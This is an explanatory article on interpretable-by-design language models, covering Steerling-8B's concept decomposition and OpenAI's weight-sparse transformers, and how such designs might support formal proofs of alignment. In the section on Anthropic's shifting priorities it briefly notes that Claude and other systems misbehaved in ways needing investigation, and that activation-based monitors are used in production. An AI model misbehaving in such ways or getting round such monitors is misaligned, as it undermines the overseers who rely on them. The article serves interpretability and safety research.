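# Interpretable-by-design models and the prospects for a formal theory of alignment

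## What interpretable by design means and why it bears on formal alignment

Interpretability research studies how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs. Most of it is post-hoc, meaning that developers train a network for performance alone and researchers then try to explain the result. A smaller line of work studies networks that are interpretable by design, or intrinsically interpretable, which are built or trained under constraints meant to make their computation readable. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what the people they serve want. Some researchers hope to define that aim mathematically, so that they could prove that a given system meets the definition. Interpretability matters to this goal because a proof about a large network is probably infeasible unless someone understands the network well enough to keep the proof short.

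### How a transformer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions in the text, so that "river" can affect the numbers for "bank" a few words later. A set of simple units called neurons then transforms the numbers at each position. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative values into zero.

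Those fixed numbers are the weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the text. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute from a particular text. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes activations in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) as long lists of numbers between the input words and the output words, and acknowledges that nobody can easily decode them.

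After its last layer, the model produces logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is e raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, and nothing in this procedure favours weights that a person can understand.

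### Superposition

Researchers studying trained networks repeatedly found neurons that responded to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across several neurons.

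Two neurons can represent three features. If the horizontal axis is the first neuron's activation and the vertical axis is the second's, features A, B and C can be arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, we project the current activations onto its arrow and treat any negative result as zero. If only A is present, the projections onto A, B and C are 1, −½ and −½, so the reading is exactly right. If A and B are present together, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so both features are read at half strength. The scheme works well as long as the features seldom occur together, but neither neuron has a single meaning.

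The common remedy is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features with only a few active at a time. Researchers then study the list instead of the neurons. The list reproduces the original activations only approximately.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire who worked on the early studies of InceptionV1, disputes that networks are tangled in this way and now thinks that he and others misread their results. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) attributes the apparent tangle to faults in that network's architecture, made worse by weak tools. When Cammarata trained a version with ordinary architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B,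 an open-weight language model, he estimates that about 90% of what neurons respond to amounts to one main job and another 7% to two related jobs, with 2 to 4% not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He argues that much of what looked arbitrary comes from neurons extending their original job to related inputs. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

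Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one thing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, disputes the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Newsroomamerica.com's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites two more critics. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of alignment, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

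The 90% and 0.01% figures need not conflict, despite the large gap between them. Cammarata counts neurons whose triggers a person can name. A name like "boats" isn't enough to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on an untested text, or what later layers will do with the result. It may be enough for an engineer looking for the cause of a fault, but proving something about the network also requires the numbers.

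### Explaining a network afterwards or constraining it beforehand

In 2019, before today's language models, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against explaining black-box models after the fact in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a model on every input would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong on some inputs, and its user cannot tell which. She also denied that models generally have to be opaque to be accurate. When the data are meaningful measurements, such as a patient's age or a defendant's record, she held that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. That evidence does not apply directly to language, where the raw input is a string of tokens and no one has a ready list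 of the measurements that matter.

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to language models in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey published by the Association for Computational Linguistics. They find the same weakness across post-hoc methods. Some methods vary the input and fit a simple approximation of the model's behaviour near that input. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on the activations, can show that information about a concept is present but not that the model uses it. Sparse autoencoders leave a reconstruction error. Experiments that alter a component and measure the effect on the output come closer to the real computation, but they produce many local findings that are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

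By their own causal test, a method counts as intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. This test is looser than it sounds, because an ordinary neuron also lies on that path. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, an ordinary network would nearly pass without anyone designing it to. Much of what makes a model interpretable by design must therefore be that someone imposed the structure on purpose and knows what it guarantees.

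Gao and colleagues sort the designs into five families. They stress that the families overlap.

Functional transparency means building a model from operations that a person can inspect one at a time. The classic example is the generalised additive model, which dates from 1986:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f depends on a single input, so a doctor could plot the curve for age and read off its contribution to a risk score. The curves are the whole model, not a summary of it. This form cannot express interactions between inputs, such as a drug that is dangerous only to old people. A later version adds a term for each pair of inputs, but with twenty inputs that means 190 more terms to read.

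Concept alignment ties a model's internal variables to ideas that people recognise. In a concept bottleneck, one part of the network maps the input to a set of named concepts, and another part predicts from those concepts alone. The prediction may therefore lose information that the concepts don't capture.

Representational decomposability means keeping different factors of meaning in separate parts of a model's internal space. Backpack language models, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, store several fixed "sense vectors" for every word in the vocabulary, each for a different meaning or use. To predict the next word, the model multiplies the sense vectors of the words so far by non-negative weights and adds them up. A researcher can see how much each sense contributed and can edit one sense without disturbing much else. Because the model can only combine senses by adding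 them, it may not capture what two words mean together when neither suggests that meaning alone.

Explicit modularity splits the network into separate modules, called experts, and a router picks which of them handle each token. Large developers already use such "mixture of experts" models because they save computation, but usually train the router to spread the load evenly, regardless of whether each expert has a recognisable subject. MONET, a design from 2025, uses a compact set of parameters to build a vast number of tiny experts, in the hope that each will represent one feature. This creates a new problem in training, because the router can neglect many of the experts.

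Latent sparsity keeps the architecture mostly standard and relies on pressure toward sparsity during training to produce structure. For example, researchers train a transformer with most of its weights at zero and look for small circuits among the remaining weights.

Researchers have no agreed test of whether these designs succeed. Gao and colleagues point out that researchers mostly measure proxies such as sparsity, and that a sparse network can still have neurons with mixed meanings. Researchers have also tested most of the designs only at small or moderate scale. The survey's claim that a model can be readable and still perform well remains mostly unproven for the largest language models.

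### Why a proof would need understanding

Two of the best-known post-hoc programmes have adopted more modest goals. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand how networks work by breaking them into readable components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that over the past year the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and other work was more urgent. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on reading that reasoning, and Claude and other systems had misbehaved in ways that needed investigation. Tools that translate activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though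 Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described it as a pivot away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited a case from Anthropic's work in which adding a fixed direction to a model's activations worked better than more complex methods. These are sensible choices for teams that have to deal with present models, and neither team claimed that full understanding is impossible. But less effort now goes into work that might have given people who hope to prove things about networks the understanding they need.

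A formal theory of alignment would define mathematically what it means for an AI system to be aligned with its principal, the person or group it is supposed to serve. The definition would have to be exact enough that any given system either meets it or doesn't, and that a computer program could check a proof that a system meets it. No such theory exists. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, listed one as the first of four parts in his sketch of a permanent solution, *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (Leike, 2022). The other three are a fair process for finding out what people value, training methods that produce fully aligned systems, and tools for proving that a trained system is aligned.

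Leike thought the theory and the proof were probably the hardest parts, and his first concern about the proof was size. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights. A theorem about GPT-3 has to include all of them, so at one byte per weight, stating it takes at least 175 gigabytes. The theorem also has to cover every possible input, and there are far too many to check one by one. Leike put the number at about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. GPT-3 accepts up to 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which gives a similar estimate of roughly 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ inputs.

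When Leike wrote, the best verification methods could show that tiny changes to an image would not alter the output of small classifiers, such as those that recognise handwritten digits. A proof would also be hard, he argued, because the values in the theorem would be fuzzy and perhaps stored in another faulty network, and because the proof would have to cover odd cases even though most possible inputs are random noise that no user would type. He suggested that verification might end up looking like interpretability, with researchers understanding every neuron in the model and using that knowledge to write a much more compact proof.

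Understanding how a program works can shorten proofs about it. Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number and we want to prove that its output is always even. Testing every input would take about 18 billion billion runs, but someone who reads the code and sees that its last step doubles a whole number can prove it in one line. The additive model allows a similar shortcut. With twenty inputs of a hundred possible values each, there are 10⁴⁰ combinations, far too many to search for the highest risk score the model can give. But since the score is a sum of separate curves, its maximum is f₀ plus the highest point of each curve, which takes only 2,000 evaluations to find. The result is the exact maximum over all combinations, including those that no patient will ever present.

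Superposition makes this sort of shortcut harder. In the example with three arrows, the readings were right for one feature at a time and wrong for two at once. If pairs are rare, a researcher can ignore the error and still predict the network's usual behaviour very well. But a proof has to bound the error for every combination of features, and a large network would have an enormous number of them. Similarly, a theorem about the features in a sparse autoencoder establishes nothing certain about the network itself without a bound on the reconstruction error for every input. If an approximate explanation is wrong in unknown places, as Rudin complains, a proof that relies on it is missing a step.

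Designing a network to be readable could in principle supply that step, because the designer knows what structure holds on all inputs without inferring it from samples. How much it supplies depends on which parts of the network are readable. For example, a Backpack model's final sum can be inspected, but an ordinary transformer computes the weights in that sum, so a proof about what the model will write would also have to cover that transformer.

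## Steerling-8B: a language model that predicts through named concepts

In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck as a design for classifiers. A network that identifies birds, for example, might first estimate whether a photograph shows a hooked bill or a red crown, and then choose a species from those estimates alone. Training needs labels for both the concepts and the species, and it penalises errors in each. If the second step is linear, each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept estimates. A user who sees that the network has misjudged the bill can correct that estimate and see how the prediction changes.

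A fixed list of concepts rarely covers everything that matters, especially when a model has to generate something instead of choosing from a list of species. In 2024 Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues added a second, unlabelled channel to capture what the named concepts don't cover. Ismail is a co-founder of Guide Labs, a startup that sells interpretable models. The company used the same idea in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built.

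### Making a list of concepts

Koh's method needs concept labels for the training data, and nobody had a suitable list for the range of text that language models learn from. Guide Labs built a pipeline called Atlas to produce both the list and the labels. The team split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open-weight language model, then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, covering things like its subject, purpose and tone. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

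A clustering algorithm grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". Mistral scored each of the 80,000 clusters for coherence, and the team discarded about 17,000. Mistral named the rest, and several rounds of merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. The team added short lists for tone, demographic references and matters relevant to alignment, which brought the total to 33,732, of which only eight concern alignment. The team then trained a small model to assign concepts to chunks of text and ran it over 11 billion chunks, or more than a trillion tokens.

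The labels are noisy. When Mistral rated them on text that the small model had not trained on, they averaged 2.94 out of 5 for relevance, where 3 means moderately present. In earlier checks on small samples, people gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's. Each label also covers a whole chunk and doesn't show which words express the concept.

The team tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in chunks with that label. In 55% of responses they judged the words to be a recognisable concept, in 27% they were unsure, and in 17% they saw mostly noise. In a second round, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged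 2.72 or less.

Mistral therefore seems to name lists of words at least as well as people do. But the lists came from the labelled text and the study did not use Steerling-8B, so the study cannot show whether the number Steerling-8B computes under the name "state elections" tracks state elections.

### From a passage to a logit

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time, but a diffusion model learns to fill in blanks. Training replaces random tokens with a mask token, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the rest. To write, Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 masks. It repeatedly fills in the one it is most confident about until the block is complete, then starts another block.

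The concept method also works on left-to-right models, but Madsen and colleagues prefer diffusion for two reasons. Concepts usually span several words, and a diffusion model works on a group of words at once. A diffusion model also learns during training that a mask stands for a missing word, so researchers can measure how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing it with a mask. A left-to-right model has never seen a missing word, so one might affect its output in arbitrary ways.

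At each position, the transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary model would compute its logits directly from h. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + r

The first part, k, comes from the 33,732 known concepts. Each has an activation between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from h, and a fixed direction that the model learned in training. Multiplying each direction by its activation and adding up the results gives k. The second part, u, works the same way for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels and which the model develops by itself. The remainder, r, is whatever is left. Because the step from h to a logit is linear, the logit of any token y splits in the same way:

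logit(y) = Σ aᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ bⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + r · W_y

Here a and b are the activations, K and U are the directions of the known and unknown concepts, and W_y is the list of output weights for token y. After its main training run, the model keeps only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position, so a reader has at most 160 concept contributions to look at, plus the remainder.

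This equation is exact because r is defined as whatever remains of h after subtracting the other two parts. We could get an equally exact split in any ordinary transformer by picking thousands of random directions and calling the rest a remainder, so exactness alone guarantees little. The difference between Steerling-8B's split and a random one has to come from training, which combines four losses.

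The first is the usual loss for predicting hidden tokens. The second compares the known concepts' activations with the Atlas labels. Each label covers a whole chunk, so this loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once in the chunk. For example, two tokens with activations of 0.5 give a probability of 0.75. The third trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the labelled concepts leave out of h, which shrinks the remainder. The fourth penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones.

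Training also switches off the remainder at random to discourage the model from relying on it. For much of the main run, training often replaces the model's own activations with the Atlas labels. Without this substitution, learning to predict tokens would push the activations to carry any information that helps, whether or not it fits the concept's name.

### When the sum is right and the label is wrong

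Suppose the model is completing a match report and gives the token "goal" a logit of 4.1. The concept "football" contributes 2.0, "news reporting" contributes 1.5 and the remainder contributes 0.6. The 2.0 is football's activation, 0.8, times 2.5, which is how much its direction raises the logit of "goal" per unit of activation. If an engineer sets that activation to zero and changes nothing else, the logit must fall to 2.1, which can be calculated without running the model. The remainder's contribution has to stay fixed at 0.6. If the program recalculated the remainder as whatever is left of h, its contribution would rise to 2.6 and the edit would have no effect.

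The other tokens' logits also lose whatever football contributed to them. Relative to a token whose logit football doesn't affect, "goal" becomes e² (about 7.4) times less likely.

Suppose that football's activation is 0.8 for a report about a men's team, but 0.6 for an otherwise identical report about a women's team. Its contribution to "goal" is 2.0 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Both numbers are exact, and switching the concept off removes that amount. But a quarter of the 2.0 depends on gender, which the label "football" does not mention. This is called concept leakage, and because of it, someone checking whether gender affected the prediction could search the list of contributions and find nothing.

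Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability in a way that separates these two kinds of correctness. It has five conditions:

- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone makes it, to within a chosen tolerance.
- Validity: the interventions put the model only into states that its training covered.
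- Interpretation: the description of each variable is accurate.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a chosen fraction of the prediction, and the explanation states how much is left over.

The football example can meet the first three conditions and still fail on interpretation. Steerling-8B's design guarantees nativeness, as well as exact agreement for edits like the one above. The other conditions depend on the results of training, so they need to be measured.

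The definition also covers only particular explanations of particular outputs. The authors write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". The transformer that computes whether the football concept's activation is 0.8 or 0.6 is as opaque as any other.

### How much the named concepts account for

In the example, the two concepts supply 3.5 of the 4.1, or 85%, which is close to the real figures. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), puts the concepts' average share at over 84%. Madsen and colleagues report 85% after the main training run, 88% after a shorter second run called mid-training, and 89% after further training to follow instructions.

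These figures count known and unknown concepts together, with no separate share for the known ones. If "football" and "news reporting" had both been unknown concepts, the result would still have been 85%. Unknown concepts have no names unless someone studies them after training and names them, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The published share therefore doesn't show whether the model relies mostly on named concepts or hardly uses them.

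The remainder also seems to matter more than its 11 to 15% share suggests. Guide Labs found that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when it trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without a remainder from the start, the loss was higher throughout. That model scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of commonsense, compared with 36% for the standard design. Guessing would score 25%, so leaving out the remainder nearly halved the margin over chance. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, December 2025) described an earlier version of the architecture that sent only the two concept channels to the output. By the time of the release, Guide Labs had added the remainder, which doesn't have to be interpretable.

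The share of the logit is one of four measures that Madsen and colleagues use for interpretability. Another is the concept loss, which compares the model's activations with the Atlas labels on new text. Steerling-8B scores 0.002, but this shows very little because the labels are so sparse. In the held-out test of the labels, a chunk had about eight of the 33,732 possible labels. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would score about 0.0023. The release announcement has better evidence. Given one text labelled with a concept and one without that label, the model ranks the labelled text higher for that concept about 96% of the time. This shows that the model has learned to imitate the labelling, including its mistakes.

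For the third measure, Mistral rated how well the tokens that each concept's direction favours most matched the concept's name. The average after mid-training was 3.77 out of 5, between a partial match and a good one. None of the four losses trains for this directly, so the score is evidence that many named concepts influence the output in ways that fit their names. However, Mistral also wrote the tags and named the concepts, so any weaknesses in its judgement could affect both the names and the ratings.

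The fourth measure is the overlap between the known and unknown parts, where lower is better. It was 1.9 at the end of the main run, fell to 1.5 in mid-training, and rose to 2.9 when the team trained the model to follow instructions. The version people would talk to therefore has the most overlap of the three. If the unknown concepts also hold the information in a named concept, suppressing the named concept may not remove that information.

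The paper's most surprising claim is that models become easier to understand as they grow. All four measures improved with training compute, in both diffusion and left-to-right models, though compute explained only about half to three-quarters of the variation between models. Ismail and colleagues had found that the ability to detect concepts stayed about the same across three model sizes, but they measured it differently.

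Steerling-8B scored slightly below what the team had extrapolated from the smaller models, both for the concepts' share (0.876 against a predicted 0.915) and for the match with their names (3.77 against 3.87). The overlap was better than predicted when the team extrapolated from compute alone, but worse when it treated model size and training data separately. These results suggest that the structure persists at 8 billion parameters, but they are weaker evidence that it will keep improving.

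### Steering with the concepts

If the concepts do what their names suggest, strengthening one should make the model write about it. To steer Steerling-8B, the team adds a concept's direction to the transformer's activations in several layers, before the model computes its concepts. Unlike the football edit, this change passes through layers that nobody can interpret, so the exact sum no longer predicts its effect.

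The team tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for writing quality. The last column combines the two averages using a formula that penalizes a low score on either.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming and describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
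| Steering after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was worse, and the combined score never exceeded that of prompting. At first, about a third of the concepts failed to activate however strongly the team steered. Madsen and colleagues attributed this to a lack of validity, since the model had not been trained with added directions. They therefore added such directions during mid-training, on text with a concept label for each token, and trained the model to respond to them. In a separate comparison, this improved steering and left benchmark scores almost unchanged.

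Suppressing concepts caused a different problem. When the team subtracted a concept about academic and commercial publishing, the model began to favour unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The concept's direction had been lowering the logits of those tokens, so subtracting it raised them. This follows from the equation for the logits, but someone who wants less text about publishing would not intend it. The team now removes only a concept's positive contributions.

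### Whether readable concepts cost capability

Rudin claims that models need not be opaque to be accurate, and Guide Labs extends this claim to language models. According to Guide Labs, a concept module lowers performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models get larger.

The main evidence comes from scaling runs in which Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models, with and without concepts, on the same data. For each of four compute budgets, they trained several model sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget. Ten times more compute lowered that loss by about 13% for left-to-right models without concepts and 15% for those with them. For diffusion models, the figures were about 11% and 15%.

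If those trends continued, the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones, but the authors don't claim this. They attribute the steeper improvement to the smallest concept models doing unusually badly, a problem that shrinks as the models grow. Every concept model uses the same full list of concepts, whatever its size, so the concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest one and only 4% in Steerling-8B.

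The compute budgets listed for the concept models range from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a thirtyfold range, and those for the ordinary models stop at 10²⁰, although the paper describes the runs as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², which extends the range to nearly four orders of magnitude, but the paper reports no ordinary model of that size trained on the same data. The claim that the performance penalty stays fixed therefore rests on direct comparisons at small scale and extrapolation beyond it. The extrapolation was fairly accurate, predicting a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B when the actual figure was 2.72.

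Benchmarks give a rougher comparison, because the models differ in data, training methods and compute as well as in their use of concepts. The scores therefore cannot isolate the effect of the concepts. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven tests. Six open models of similar size, including versions of LLaMA, Gemma and OLMo, used 2 to 16 times more training compute and averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Steerling-8B scored about 11% below their mean, close to the reported figure of roughly 10%, and 23% below the best of them. The gap was larger after training to follow instructions. On a different set of six tests, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6%, about a quarter below the mean of the five models it was compared with.

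Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), who work outside the company, made a cleaner comparison, though on a tiny scale. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, they trained five small language models on the same collection of simple stories, with 623 concepts that they extracted by following the Atlas method. The five were an ordinary model, a concept bottleneck with no remainder, one with an unrestricted remainder, an imitation of Steerling, and their own design.

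The comparison used perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and roughly measures how many tokens a model is choosing between. The pure bottleneck's perplexity was more than ten times that of the ordinary model. Adding a remainder closed most of the gap.

In the paper's own design, the concept part trains on its own, and a separate remainder learns to correct its errors but cannot change it. This stops the remainder from taking over work that the concepts could have done. The design had the lowest perplexity of the four readable models, but with the remainder switched off, it did about as badly as the pure bottleneck.

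Barbiero and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". A good design can add an unreadable remainder without spoiling the readable part, but most of the improvement from a very poor language model to a usable one still comes from the remainder. A list of 623 concepts is short, and 33,732 would no doubt do better, but Guide Labs' own test without a remainder also showed a clear loss, even though it kept the full list and the unknown concepts. Concept models can keep nearly all their capability, as the company says, but so far only by leaving part of the computation unexplained.

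The same experiments had mixed results on control. When the researchers intervened on concepts and measured the average change in the predicted tokens, the Steerling-like model responded least of the four. The comparison was uneven because they changed activations directly in the other models but added directions to early layers in this one, as the real Steerling-8B requires. In a second test, they turned groups of related concepts fully on or off, and the Steerling-like model showed the sharpest contrast. Suppressing a group made its associated words almost disappear.

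Barbiero and colleagues also tested how many of Steerling-8B's known concepts are needed to account for how its output state responds to small changes in the input. About 500 covered nearly all of the response. This is hard to reconcile with the limit of 32 known concepts per position, unless they ran the model without that limit. They left the unknown concepts out of the calculation, so the result shows how concentrated the named part of the model is, but not how much of the whole prediction it supplies. Keeping only the 16 strongest concepts damaged the predictions, though it would make the model much easier to inspect.

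These researchers are promoting a rival design, so they have an incentive to find weaknesses in Steerling. They also have a connection to the company, since Guide Labs thanks one of them, Pietro Barbiero, for comments on its paper. However, they published their code, and their models are small enough for others to retrain.

### What someone could prove about it

Steerling-8B allows one kind of guarantee that an ordinary transformer doesn't. A developer can calculate the maximum amount that the named concepts could push the model towards a particular token. No activation can exceed 1, and only 32 named concepts can be active at a position, so the push can't exceed the sum of the 32 highest positive values of K · W for that token. Finding this limit takes one calculation for each of the 33,732 concepts, and the limit holds for every possible input.

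The same method gives a limit for the unknown concepts, but not for the remainder. Because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave out of h, a useful limit on it would require understanding what the whole transformer can produce.

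## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

Steerling-8B has readable concepts near its output, but an ordinary transformer computes them. Nearly every weight in such a transformer is nonzero, so any neuron can draw on thousands of numbers. To make the transformer itself readable, a team led by Leo Gao at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are exactly zero (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across many units, as happens in superposition. The team hoped to find a small circuit for each behaviour, meaning a subset of units and connections that carries it out.

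### Training with few connections

The models follow the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and learn from Python code that versions of GPT-4 wrote. Most have eight layers and represent each position in the text with 2,048 numbers, called channels.

Training begins with all the weights in use. After each update, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a row contains 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05 and the program keeps half, the row becomes 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero can return if the next update makes it large enough to keep. The fraction of weights kept falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

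The team also limits the activations, keeping only the largest quarter at each point in the network. The one component left dense is a table that raises or lowers the score of each possible next token based on the current token. Anyone can read this table directly, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

### Cutting out a circuit

Even these models have too many connections for a person to read. To find the ones responsible for a particular behaviour, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one task it chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to end a string, and in another its choice depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

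The team divides the network into nodes. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one of the 2,048 channels. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, a pruning program learns which nodes to switch off, with one penalty for errors on the task and another for each node it keeps. The goal is the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

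Switching a node off means fixing its activation at its average over the training text, which is called mean ablation. The node then carries no information about the current text, but later layers still receive a typical value from it.

### Two circuits small enough to draw

The circuit for closing strings relies on a single attention head. In an attention head, each position has a key and a value, and the current position has a query. The head multiplies the query by every key, converts the results into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to average the values.

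In the first layer, one neuron's output is positive at an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another's is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 10 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other positions. The opening mark then gets 99.9% of the attention, so the head copies the value there almost exactly. The sign of that value determines whether the model writes a single or double mark.

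The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including those nine. In an ordinary transformer with 2,048 channels, a single neuron would have 4,096. Having fewer edges would help someone trying to prove something about the model. A zero weight transmits nothing on any input, so the list of 41 edges is complete even for programs that nobody has tested. The claim that only nine of them matter is weaker, since it comes from text written for this task.

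Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another list. One channel of an attention head detects opening brackets. The head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text, so it averages the detector's output, and this average serves as a measure of nesting depth. A second head has a fixed score that draws attention away from the text, so it signals a nested list only when the average is high enough to outweigh that score.

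Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. If the detector gives 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, a nested list with three opening brackets in 30 tokens averages 0.1. If the list grows to 150 tokens without any more opening brackets, the average falls to 0.02, below the 0.05 for a flat list with one bracket in 20 tokens. The team therefore predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as flat, and the full, unpruned model did. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when the team put unmatched opening brackets in a comment above it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists.

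The published bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the team simplified it by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. Its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out have another 1,217. The team doubts that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task. The team interpreted circuits for three tasks, which it chose because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

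### Smaller circuits at a high cost

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with about the same training loss. When the team ablated only a task's circuit, performance on that task collapsed, so the circuits included something the model needed.

Making a model sparser without changing its size shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gives smaller circuits and lower loss. However, the team has had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A review a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still gives that as the limit.

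Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. According to the paper's appendix, graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software could recover some of the lost speed, but Gao and colleagues think these models can't be made as efficient as dense ones, and they don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way.

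The researchers mainly hope to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size. In the post announcing the paper, leogao (2025) suggested that fully understanding a model as capable as GPT-3 could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, asked in reply how the method would scale to circuits such as those for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper acknowledges that, even on optimistic assumptions, circuits for complex behaviour would be so large that people might need other AI systems to interpret them, and that some behaviour may have no simple description.

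### Bridges to dense models

The team also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with a "bridge" at each layer that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. During training, the converted activations have to match the other model's own activations, and the predictions of hybrid models have to stay close to the dense model's. In a hybrid, one model runs up to some layer, a bridge converts its activations, and the other model runs the remaining layers.

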